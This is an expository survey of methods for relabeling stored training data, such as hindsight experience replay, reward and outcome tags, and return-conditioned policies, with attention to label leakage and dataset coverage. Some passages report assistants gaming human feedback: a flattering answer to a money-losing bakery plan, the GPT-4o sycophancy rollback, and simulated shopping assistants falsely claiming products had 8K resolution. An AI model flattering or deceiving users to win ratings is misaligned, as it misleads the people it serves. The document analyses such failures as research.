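# Relabeling Training Data After the Fact: Methods, Leakage and Lessons for AI Alignment

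## What is rewritten and what stays fixed

Chatbots, robots and software agents learn much of what they do from stored examples of behavior. Each example contains a request, what the system did in response and, usually, a judgment of how well it did. Relabeling means changing part of a stored example while leaving the recorded behavior unchanged. An engineer might give a robot's failed attempt a different goal, or replace the score on a chatbot's answer, and then train on the altered example so that the model learns something different from the same behavior.

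Relabeling existing data takes less time and money than collecting new behavior, which in some settings nobody can responsibly collect. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a half-trained medical system, which no hospital would let practice on patients. But a new label adds information, often from a person or a model with access to the outcome, and no label can add behavior that nobody recorded. Every method of this kind therefore raises two questions. What information do the new labels add? And what can the data still not show, however anyone labels it?

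### The parts of a record

A training record is a tuple (x, y, r, c): a prompt or goal x, the behavior y that followed, a score r and a comment c. The behavior y is an answer for a chatbot, or a whole run of alternating situations and actions for a robot or software agent. Some fields are often empty.

Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan for a subscription bakery. The plan lists a price of $20 per box and a cost of $26 to bake and deliver it. The assistant calls the idea exciting and the plan ready to launch. The user rates the answer 5 out of 5, opens the bakery and closes it within a year. Here x is the plan with the user's question, y is the praise and r is 5. The record doesn't include the failure of the business unless someone adds it later.

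Reinforcement learning has a precise version of this bookkeeping. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, write a run as a goal followed by states, actions and rewards: (g, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_T, a_T, r_T). Relabeling puts a new goal g′ in place of g and recomputes every reward under g′, while the states and actions stay as they were. Their illustration is a walk to the supermarket that happens to pass the dentist. The same walk is a success for the goal of reaching the dentist and a failure for the goal of reaching the office. (Hindsight experience replay, the most common method of this type, picks a goal that the run did reach.)

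Swapping the goal is legitimate under two conditions. First, the goal must not affect how the world responds. This holds for a walker, since the streets are the same wherever the walker intends to go. Second, someone must be able to score the old behavior against the new goal. This is easy for positions on a map but much harder for advice, which a person or another model has to judge.

Conversation adds a complication because the user reacts to what the model says. The 5 out of 5 rating and the failed bakery both followed from this particular praise. If an editor turns the praise into a warning, the recorded rating and outcome no longer match the answer. A warned user might have raised the price or rated the answer 2.

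### How a model learns from records

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. In a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer. Training changes those probabilities, and the standard methods differ in which fields of the record they use.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce recorded answers, one token at a time. It uses x and y but ignores r, so the model is trained to copy the bakery praise just as it would a good answer.

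In reinforcement learning, the model produces behavior, a reward signal scores it, and the update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If user ratings are the reward, training on the bakery record makes the model more likely to praise.

On-policy training uses only behavior from the current version of the model, while off-policy training also uses behavior from older versions or other systems. Levine and colleagues define offline training as learning from a dataset that is complete before training starts, with a model that doesn't act until training ends. Matthews and colleagues point out that relabeling generally makes data off-policy, because a policy given the new goal would have acted differently.

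A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. The label is relative, and Lambert stresses that both answers can be wrong. An engineer can easily turn ratings into pairs by matching a prompt's highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one, which would make the bakery praise a winner.

A reward model learns from many such pairs to score any answer with a single number. Usually, the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores and is given by σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1.

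Direct preference optimization, or DPO, doesn't use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the original model. Flipping the label on a pair reverses the direction of its update, so a wrong label trains the model to favor the worse answer.

### Six changes to one record

The table shows the main kinds of rewriting applied to the bakery record. The preference row assumes the dataset has a second, blunter answer to the same question.

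| What changes | As recorded | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal or instruction | "What do you think of my plan?" | "Cheer me up about my plan." |
| Outcome tag | None | "The business failed," placed ahead of the answer |
| Reward | 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Preference label | Praise beats the blunter answer | The blunter answer beats praise |
| Answer | Praise | Praise for the idea and a warning that each box loses $6 |
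| Surrounding prompt | No standing instructions | "Flatter the user," placed above the conversation |

Only the edited answer touches the recorded behavior. "Rewriting" is the wider word and covers that edit too; the other five changes are relabeling.

Automated systems now write instructions like the new one in the first row. In *AgentHER* (2026), one language model reads a summary of what a software agent achieved and invents a user request that would make the run a perfect success. A second model rejects the request unless the run supports every claim in it. A request to be cheered up would probably pass this check, and the new record would be accurate but useless for training an assistant to notice the $6.

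Changing the prompt can just as easily turn a decent answer into a failure. Lambert describes a way to build preference pairs for instruction following: ask a model for a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with "g", ask again without that rule, and store both poems under the prompt that includes it. The second poem now loses for breaking a rule that its writer never received. (Context distillation also trains on an answer under a different prompt from the one that produced it, usually with instructions removed.)

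### Filtering and fresh behavior

Filtering removes some records from the dataset and leaves the rest unchanged. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that when a dataset mixes good and bad behavior, picking out the good part is enough to get a better policy than the one that produced the data. In language models, the common form of filtering is rejection sampling, in which the model writes ten to thirty or more answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and engineers fine-tune on the best.

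How well a filter works depends on the score it uses. Filtering by user rating would keep the bakery record, which users rated highly, but filtering by what happened to the business would remove it. The dataset might then contain no plan with a price below cost, whereas relabeling would keep the plan and change what a model learns from it.

In practice, engineers combine the two. In *CoachSI* (2026), a language coach talks a robot through a task with step-by-step instructions. The researchers keep only the runs that succeed, then replace every coaching instruction with the original task instruction, so that the robot appears to have succeeded with that instruction alone. Because the coach outputs no movements, the actions in these runs are the robot's own and carry "no new action knowledge". The researchers therefore train only the part of the model that predicts video of what will happen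 next, and freeze the part that chooses actions. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on robot models that take in images and language, similarly describes most earlier language relabeling as broadening the range of instructions that a policy can follow.

Relabeled data sometimes includes new behavior as well as new labels, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an improvement. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) uses a language model to read an agent's runs and write lessons into a knowledge base. A run labeled "fail" leads to notes on what went wrong, while the same behavior relabeled as passing a different task leads to notes on what to do. Success rates rose on every benchmark. But the agent also attempted the relabeled tasks again and did not always repeat the original run, so some of the gain may come from new behavior rather than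 the labels.

### What enters with a new label

Lowering the bakery rating from 5 to 1 adds information that the assistant did not have, because the new rating reflects the bakery's closure. Whether this does any harm depends on why the bakery closed. The plan showed a loss on each box, so the lower score rewards careful reading. If a flood had closed a sound bakery, the same score would penalize the answer for something that no reader of the plan could have foreseen, and the model would learn to underestimate bakeries' prospects. Label leakage is information in a label that will be unavailable to the model, or will not hold, when someone uses the model.

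The original 5 is also flawed, because the user gave it before anything had happened. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The update also included other changes, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal.

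A controlled experiment is closer to the bakery example. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on the preferences of customers simulated by a larger language model. Only the assistant could see the products' features. A customer's utility was 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought a product without the required feature. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When customers judged the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell below zero. In one exchange, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

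The researchers then let the simulated customers learn how the purchase had worked out before giving feedback. Satisfaction and utility now rose together, and the assistant admitted that no product had 8K resolution. A study with human participants also favored the second method. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to who supplies the forecast. A customer's guess about the future depends on what the assistant has just said, so the assistant can earn a better score by inflating the guess. A simulated outcome can come from a model without access to the conversation, in which case persuasion doesn't affect it.

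### What the data still cannot show

Even if the lower score on the bakery answer is right and leaks nothing, the record still contains no good advice. Training on it teaches the model to praise less in such a case, but not what to do instead. DPO has a known weakness here, which Lambert calls preference displacement. Training can lower the probability of both the winning and the losing answer, with a larger drop for the losing one. Some researchers suspect that the freed probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data.

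Coverage, informally, is the extent to which a dataset contains the situations and actions that a good policy would need. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the safety of offline learning depends on coverage. Levine and colleagues note that if no record shows the high-reward behavior, it may be impossible to discover. Since the algorithm can do nothing about that, they assume adequate coverage. The dataset need not contain whole behaviors, though. Levine and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from records of one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers.

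Even with perfect labels, a learner can fail in situations that its dataset lacks. Levine and colleagues restate a theorem about a learner trained on a fixed dataset that gives the best action for every situation in it. Let ε be the learner's error rate on situations like those in the data and H the number of steps in a task. The best possible guarantee on its total mistakes grows with H²ε, because one mistake can lead to a situation outside the dataset, where more mistakes follow. If the learner can act and someone labels the situations it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the two bounds are 100 mistakes and one, ignoring a constant. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same distinction in general terms between a learner that explores, which creates its own coverage, and an offline learner, which cannot improve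 the coverage it is given.

Language models have already learned a great deal from pretraining. For these models, *The Coverage Principle* (2025) defines coverage as the probability that the pretrained model gives to high-quality answers. A model that has read a lot about small businesses can probably write the warning about the $6 even if no record contains one, so the bakery case is less hopeless than it looks. How much the dataset itself must contain depends on the method. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and similar offline methods need broad coverage to guarantee reaching the best policy, whereas partial coverage can be enough for reinforcement learning that generates new answers.

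Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how low the starting probability can be. They rewarded four models for producing one particular movie quotation, with no reward for near misses. A model that produced it 3.5% of the time before training reached 99.9%, while one that started at 0.5% reached only 10%. Every model that started at 0% stayed there, including versions first trained not to produce the quotation.

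A finer reward changed some of these results. With credit for partial resemblance, the model that had started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, credit for intermediate steps raised another model from about 4% to 92%, compared with 10% under an all-or-nothing reward. However, this was only one problem, the judge already had the key parts of the solution, and a version of the model trained away from the right answer stayed at 0% even with credit for intermediate steps. The finer reward also depended on a steady supply of new attempts, some slightly closer to the target than the last. A fixed dataset provides no new attempts, so scoring the bakery record more finely would not change the praise it contains.

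## Replacing the goal with the one that was reached

Hindsight experience replay (HER) learns from failed attempts while keeping an all-or-nothing reward. It changes the goal to one that the attempt reached, so the attempt counts as a success. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain the idea with a hockey example in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. A player shoots at the net and the puck goes wide to the right. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns almost nothing from the miss, but the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

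### The algorithm

HER needs a policy that takes two inputs, the current state and a goal. The reward is −1 for every step on which the goal is unmet and 0 when it is met. Training repeats five steps:

1. Pick a goal g and a starting state, and let the agent act toward g, with some randomness so that it tries new things.
2. Store every step of the run as a state, an action, a reward and a next state, together with g.
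3. Pick one or more goals g′ that the run actually reached, such as its final state.
4. Store each step again with g′ in place of g, and recompute the reward under g′.
5. Train on a random batch of original and relabeled steps, then start a new run.

The third step requires a rule that turns any state into a goal that the state satisfies. For a robot moving a box, the goal is the box's position in that state.

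As with the walk to the supermarket, relabeling is legitimate here because the goal doesn't affect the outcome of an action. The learning rule must also work regardless of which goal the agent was pursuing when it acted. HER uses off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a, g), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible toward g. Each update moves Q(s, a, g) toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g), where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action a′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. This formula doesn't depend on why the agent chose a, so a step taken while pursuing g is equally good evidence about g′.

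In HER, the agent keeps collecting new runs as it trains, so the training isn't offline. At first it reaches only easy goals that random movement happens to hit. As it improves, it reaches harder goals, which are then used to relabel its runs. Andrychowicz and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum.

### Flipping bits

The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay" uses a row of n bits. The agent sees the current row and a target row, and each action flips one bit. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts by flipping bits at random will practically never reach the target. It receives a reward of −1 on every step, so it can't learn which actions are better. Methods that encourage exploration don't solve this, because the agent could still visit only a tiny fraction of the rows.

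Suppose an agent starts at 0000 with target 1111 and flips bits 1, 3, 1 and 4, passing through 1000, 1010 and 0010 and ending at 0011. Under the original target, every step gets a reward of −1. Relabeling changes the target to 0011, so the last step gets 0 instead. The agent can now learn from that step that flipping bit 4 turns 0010 into the target, and later updates raise the value of any action that leads to 0010. Because the target is an input to the network, learning to reach 0011 also helps with 1111, which the agent has never reached.

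A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task only up to 13 bits (8,192 possible rows) without relabeling, but it easily solved 50 bits (over a quadrillion) with relabeling.

The agent in the four-bit run also wasted two steps by flipping bit 1 and then flipping it back. A learner that copied the relabeled run would copy these steps too. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, point out that a relabeled action is guaranteed to be optimal only for reaching the next state. In their experiments, Q-learning beat plain copying on relabeled data, and adding a copying objective to Q-learning made it worse. Copying helped only when restricted to actions that the learner estimated had brought it closer to the goal. They also explain that rewards of −1 and 0 work much better than 0 and 1 because the first pair makes the value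 estimate a count of the steps still to go.

### Robot arms and the choice of goals

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks. It had to push a box to a spot on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. A run counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. Without HER, the learning algorithm solved none of the tasks. A bonus for visiting unfamiliar states produced some progress on sliding only. With HER, the arm learned all three almost perfectly, although for lifting the researchers started half of the training runs with the box already in the gripper. (They later found that they could drop this help by placing some of the targets on the table.)

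Partial credit, which had helped some of the language models in the movie-quotation experiment, did not help here. The researchers tried several rewards based on the distance between object and target, and neither the plain algorithm nor HER solved any task with them. They suggest that one reason is that such rewards penalize the arm for clumsily pushing the box in the wrong direction. In some experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

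The simplest way to choose a replacement goal, called "final", uses the last state of the run. The "future" method picks k random states that came later in the same run than the step being stored. Every method that drew goals from the same run worked for pushing and lifting, but only "future", with k at 4 or 8, came close to solving the sliding task. Drawing random states from the whole of training worked worst. Raising k above 8 hurt performance because the original goals became too rare in the data.

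The researchers moved the lifting policy to a physical robot without further training, and it succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. The simulator had given the policy the exact position of the box, but the real robot had to estimate it from a camera. After the researchers retrained the policy with random errors of about 1 cm added to the simulated observations, it succeeded in 5 of 5 trials.

The method has since spread beyond robots. In symbolic regression, a program searches for a formula that fits given data. *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) replaces the target data with the output of a formula that the program built during the search, which turns a failed search into a successful one for different data.

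*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) notes that HER can learn only about goals that lie along the agent's path, and in a large world each run passes a small fraction of them. Matthews and colleagues avoid choosing goals by updating on every goal at every step, including goals that the run missed. Their test is a video game with 512 goals, such as collecting wood or reaching a certain dungeon level. Their network outputs value estimates for all the goals at once, which ran over 250 times faster than storing a copy of each step for every goal. The method helped with hard goals but sometimes did worse on easy ones, because the network has to process the scene without receiving the goal as an input. Matthews and colleagues therefore use it to teach a second network that does receive the goal.

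### Tasks that are not places

Many tasks have no end state. If a robot should run fast while saving energy, no single moment of a run counts as having achieved this. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, extend relabeling to such tasks by supposing that an expert produced the run and inferring what the expert was trying to do. Inferring a reward function from behavior is known as inverse reinforcement learning. (Return-conditioned policies take another route and use the run's total score as its label.)

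Let τ be a run, ψ a task and r_ψ the reward function for that task. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best way to relabel is to draw a task with probability

q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp( Σₜ r_ψ(sₜ, aₜ) − log Z(ψ) ).

Here p(ψ) is how common the task is to begin with, and the sum is the score the run would have earned on it. log Z(ψ) is the best score any policy could achieve on the task, counting a bonus for varied actions. The exponent therefore compares the run with the best possible performance on each task.

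Suppose a run would score 9 on task A and 2 on task B, and the two tasks are equally common. Using raw scores, the formula would choose A with a probability of 99.9%. But if log Z is 10 for A and 2 for B, subtracting it leaves −1 for A and 0 for B, and the formula would choose B with a probability of 73%. Without this adjustment, most runs would be labeled with whichever task has the largest rewards. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by adding a constant to the reward for one task. The unadjusted version gave that task's label to a disproportionate share of the runs, and a policy trained to copy them performed poorly. Adding the constant did not affect the adjusted version.

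HER with final states is the special case where the reward is 0 if the run ends in state ψ and minus infinity if it ends anywhere else. Since exp(−∞) is 0, this rules out every goal except the final state. The reward ignores how long the run took and how much energy it used, and Eysenbach and colleagues concede that it is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about". *How Far I'll Go* (2022) calls the reward peculiar and impossible to implement in practice, and argues that HER is not optimal for most reward functions.

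A small grid illustrates the difference. One recorded run goes from A to B, and another crosses it on the way from C to D. Final-state relabeling treats the first run only as a way to reach B. The inverse method can also label steps from A with the goal D, since an agent could switch paths at the crossing. When agents were trained with Q-learning on each version of the data, only the one with inverse relabeling could reach every goal. On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, the inverse method learned at least as fast as every alternative, while final-state relabeling did worse on some tasks than picking goals at random.

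Computing log Z exactly would mean solving each task first, so practical versions have to approximate it. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate it from the other records in a training batch. Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, use a ranking instead. They score the new run and earlier runs on a random set of candidate tasks, then assign the new run the task on which it ranks highest. A variant that needs less computation skips the ranking and subtracts the agent's expected score on each task from the run's actual score. Across five simulated environments, the ranking method reached higher final performance than the alternatives, in some cases with 20% as much interaction with the environment.

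One of these environments rewards an agent for reaching a goal while staying away from an obstacle. Suppose the agent wanders along a curved path to some point. HER moves the goal to the end of the path and leaves the obstacle where it was. Generalized Hindsight also moves the obstacle, placing it inside the curve so that the detour would be the best route.

### When luck looks like skill

An otherwise legitimate swap of goals can still mislead the learner if the environment is random. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) proves that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, meaning that once the value estimates are correct, the updates keep them correct on average. The paper also constructs random environments in which HER is biased.

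We can add one action, a jump, to any world with S states. The jump sends the agent to a state chosen uniformly at random and freezes it there for the rest of the run, so it reaches any given goal with probability 1/S.

After a jump, the agent stays where it landed, so every later state in the run is the landing state, and HER must choose it as the new goal. Every relabeled jump is therefore a success. Suppose there are 100 states and the agent stores four relabeled copies of each original jump. Out of 500 stored jumps, the 400 with relabeled goals all succeed, while an average of one succeeds among the 100 that keep their original goals. The learner then estimates that a jump has an 80.2% chance (401 out of 500) of reaching the goal, when the true chance is 1%.

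In general, if a share α of the stored steps is relabeled, goals are uniformly distributed and the agent jumps equally often whatever its goal, HER estimates the chance at α + (1 − α)/S. More data doesn't help, because the error comes from how the goals are chosen. If all other moves always succeed and γ is 0.98, an agent with these estimates would jump rather than walk to any goal 12 or more steps away.

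This is label leakage, because the relabeled goal contains the result of a random draw that the agent cannot know when it chooses its action. The leak is harmless in a deterministic world, where the state and the action already determine what happens next. Here the agent gets credit for good luck, whereas the flooded bakery got a lower score because of bad luck. Blier and Ollivier compare the effect to hindsight bias, people's tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once they know it.

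In a noisy test world with the jump added, HER failed to learn, while the same kind of learner without relabeling succeeded. The same paper also introduces an unbiased method that calculates the contribution of very rare rewards directly, so it needs no hindsight goals. Giving up hindsight goals removes the bias but also much of the benefit, since the method's updates were noisier and it couldn't learn to push a box with a robot arm, which HER learns easily.

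### Weighting the lucky runs down

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) keeps the hindsight goals but corrects for the luck involved in reaching them. Schramm and colleagues describe the problem as survivorship bias and say that an agent affected by it tends to "run red lights". In one example, a short route to the goal crosses a patch that has a 75% chance of stopping the robot. States beyond the patch can become relabeled goals only in runs where the robot got through, so the relabeled data for those goals contains no breakdowns. HER therefore learns to take the short route, although the longer, safe one yields more reward.

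Their method gives the value estimate two goals, one that steers the agent and one that determines the reward. Only the reward goal, g_r, changes in hindsight. This lets them calculate the bias with Bayes' rule. Leaving out the steering goal and the number of steps remaining, which the full formula also includes, the relabeled data follows

P(s′ | s, a, g_r) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g_r | s′) / P(g_r | s, a).

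On the right, P(g_r | …) is the chance that HER will later pick g_r as the hindsight goal. In the jump example, this chance is 1/100 before the jump and 1 once the agent has landed on g_r. The chance of landing there is therefore 100 times too high in the relabeled data.

Dividing by that factor would seem to fix the problem, but for failed jumps the factor is 0. The relabeled data has no failures in it, and no weight can bring back records that aren't there. USHER therefore mixes in reward goals drawn uniformly at random, most of which the run did not reach. If a share β of the replacement goals comes from this uniform draw, the correct weight for each record is

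W = P(g_r | s, a) / ( β P(g_r | s, a) + (1 − β) P(g_r | s′) ).

With 100 states and β at one half, 50.5% of the jumps in the mixture are successes and 49.5% are failures. The formula gives each success a weight of about 0.02 and each failure a weight of 2. After weighting, successes make up 1% of the total, which is the true chance of success.

Outside toy examples nobody knows these probabilities, so USHER trains its network to estimate them as well. Very large or small weights make training unstable, so Schramm and colleagues limit them. They got the best performance by keeping the weights between roughly 0.77 and 1.3. The jump example requires a weight of 0.02, so the best-performing version makes only part of the correction in exchange for steadier training. They report that the remaining bias was negligible in most environments once the limits were wider than about 0.5 to 2.

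The results still favor the correction. In a simulated driving task, the agent trained with HER ran the red light, while the one trained with USHER waited. A simulated robot throwing a ball at a target, with a 50% chance of wind, hit it 75% of the time with USHER and 55% with HER. On robot-arm tasks without randomness, the two methods did equally well. A physical robot that had to get around a sometimes blocked shortcut reached 6 of 10 goals with USHER and 4 of 10 with HER. That is too few trials to prove much, but the gap was much wider in simulation (nearly 100% against about 50%). USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations for each update. Its proof also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant to what happens next. USHER did better on the throwing task even though that task broke this assumption, since the wind was fixed at the start of each throw and hidden from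 the robot.

### Skills on command

The agent waits at the red light because it estimates risk better, though waiting looks like a sign of better values. An agent rewarded only for arriving will stop if running the light makes arrival less likely. If running the light never prevented the car from arriving, the same agent would run it every time, even with unbiased estimates.

The agent's goals come from outside it. In the experiments by Matthews and colleagues, the training program draws a goal at random and gives it to the agent, and in use a person would give the command. HER makes the agent better at carrying out more commands, including some that nobody would want to give. Suppose a robot arm tries to put a cup on a shelf and knocks it to the floor. HER stores a copy of the run as a successful example of putting a cup on the floor, with the same reward of 0 that putting it on the shelf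 would have received. The robot won't necessarily drop more cups when someone asks for the shelf and may well drop fewer. But it has also become better at dropping cups on request, and nothing in the new record marks this as worse than putting them on the shelf.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behavior, but it can choose only among the tasks that its designers supply, and it assumes that an expert produced the run even when that isn't true. Generalized Hindsight can relabel a curved path as avoiding an obstacle inside the curve, even though the agent wasn't avoiding anything. The label makes the path a useful training example, but it isn't evidence of what the agent was trying to do, let alone what it should have been trying to do. Relabeled instructions for language models have the same limit, so someone still has to decide which instructions the model should follow.

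## Tagging behavior with the outcome it produced

Hindsight experience replay turns a failed run into a success by changing its goal. Another method leaves the run as a failure and tags it with that outcome. During training, the model learns to predict the recorded behavior from the situation and the result that followed. When the model is used, someone fills in the result they want. The bakery praise would be tagged "The business failed," and the model would generate the next customer's answer under the tag "The business succeeded."

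The tag can be anything an engineer can compute from a finished run, such as a goal the run reached or the reward it earned. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) treats both the same way, using the recorded actions as demonstrations of how to get the recorded outcome.

### Asking for a return

For agents, the usual tag is the return, the total reward from a given step to the end of the run. The best-known method is Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the operator of such a model sets a target return, the model predicts an action for that target, and the operator then updates the target by subtracting the reward just received before the next step.

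Training is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset, without the value estimates that can make Q-learning unstable. It doesn't need a large model. Emmons and colleagues matched much more complex methods with a two-layer network, after tuning its size. Tagging by goal beat every value-based method they tried in mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. Their networks did comparatively badly on data from random behavior.

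Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use Bayes' rule to write down what such a model learns from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

Here β(a | s) is how often the logged behavior chose action a in state s. P(g | s, a) is the chance that return g followed that action, and P(g | s) is the chance of g across all actions. The model therefore starts from the logged behavior and gives more weight to actions that often led to exactly g. The formula doesn't account for the other returns those actions led to.

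### The gambling example

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows what can go wrong in a one-step game with three actions. The logged behavior picks each action a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. Gamble A never pays exactly 1, and gamble B pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise.

| Action | Average payoff | Share in the data | Chance of a return of 1 | Share when asked for 1 |
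|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | −5 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble B | −2.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from the formula. The overall chance of a return of 1 is 1/2, so gamble B gets a share of 1/3 × 1/2 ÷ 1/2, or 1/3. When asked for a return of 1, the model chooses gamble B a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, even though it could get 1 every time. More data can't help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited amount.

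In the records tagged with 1, gamble B never loses, because luck has leaked into the label. The same leakage biases hindsight goals in random environments.

Asking a model for a higher return can lower the average return it gets. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one action always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.99, and another gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Only the second action has ever produced a return of exactly 1, so a model asked for 1 picks it every time and averages 0.01. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that asking for a high return selects actions whose returns have a high upper tail rather than a high average.

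Asking for 0.99 would solve that problem, but sometimes no request works. Suppose a good action wins 99% of the time and a bad action wins 1% of the time, but the good action makes up only 1% of the logged actions and the bad action makes up the other 99%. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded wins, so a model asked for a win picks the good action only half the time.

Luck can also come from other players. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high recorded return may reflect a weak opponent. One earlier method replaces the return with the worst-case return against any opponent, but that tag is accurate only if the game itself has no randomness.

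### Removing the luck from the tag

Paster and colleagues prove a theorem about which outcomes a model trained this way can deliver every time. An outcome z qualifies if and only if, at every step,

P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, the run ends in z).

In other words, knowing the outcome must not help predict what the environment will do next. In the gambling game, a return of 1 fails this test because it reveals how gamble B turned out, but the outcome "the agent took gamble B" passes. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that sees the whole history of the run. An earlier version omitted the history requirement, and Paster and colleagues corrected it after another group found a counterexample.

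Their method, ESPER, builds tags that pass the test in three stages:

1. A network sorts the recorded runs into clusters. A second network tries to predict the next state with the help of the cluster label, and training pushes the first network toward labels that don't help. Giving every run the same label would achieve this, so the label must also help to predict the agent's own actions.
2. Another network learns the average return in each cluster.
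3. The policy trains on the recorded actions, with the cluster's average as the tag in place of the run's own return.

In the gambling game, the ideal clustering groups runs by action. Winning and losing runs of gamble B are then both tagged −2.5, and only runs of the safe action are tagged 1.

The researchers also tested ESPER on two larger games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the data came from a strong player and half from one that put every piece in that column to exploit this weakness. The other game was a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average return, out of a possible 1. Conservative Q-learning is a standard value-based method for offline training.

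| Game | Tagged with return | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two figures for return tags in Connect Four, 0.8 in its results table and at most 0.2 in the text. A simpler network scored 0.24, which suggests the lower figure is right. In 2048, using all of the data instead of 5% didn't improve the model with return tags.

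ESPER's returns were also closer to the requested returns, which matters in offline training, where nobody can try out several targets first. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its two competing networks are sensitive to their training settings.

### What the dataset must contain

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for ordinary return tags under three conditions. The logged behavior must reach the requested return with a probability of at least α from every starting state. Each step may depart from its usual result with a probability of at most ε. And the operator must lower the target by exactly the reward received. If a task has H steps, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

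ε (1/α + 2) H².

In a task with ten steps, each worth between 0 and 1, the shortfall could be as large as 1.2 out of a maximum of 10 if α is 10% and ε is 0.1%. In a deterministic world, ε is 0 and there is no shortfall if the dataset contains the best return and the operator knows to ask for it.

That first condition can be very hard to meet, because the tag describes the rest of a run, not a single step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task in which the better opening move stands out only in runs with very high returns, which the logged behavior almost never achieves. With 20 steps, learning that move would take around ten billion runs. A value-based method needs only examples of the individual steps, since it can chain them together itself.

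For the same reason, return tags generally can't combine the good parts of different runs. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, address this by no longer requiring the target to fall by the reward received. Instead, at every step, their method sets the target to the highest return that any recorded run earned from the current state onward. In their test maze, some runs go from a starting point on the left to the goal, while the runs that start at the bottom move upward without reaching it. An agent that starts at the bottom can still target the return for reaching the goal once it meets the route from the left.

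The resulting policy is provably at least as good as any that keeps the old rule. Across nine simulated locomotion datasets, the method raised a simple network's total score from 524, with the best of three fixed targets, to 602. The gain for Decision Transformer was small, from 673 to 688, and a method that also uses value estimates scored 808.

The new rule does not correct for luck. Suppose one action always returns 0.99 and another has a 1% chance of returning 1. The highest recorded return is 1, so the method would choose the second action. The theorem that the method can recover its target policy exactly from enough data assumes a deterministic environment.

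### Conditioning on success

A tag that records only whether the run succeeded is safer. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating the successful runs exactly never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. In the example with the rare good action, this raises the rate from about 2% to 50%, which is still far from optimal.

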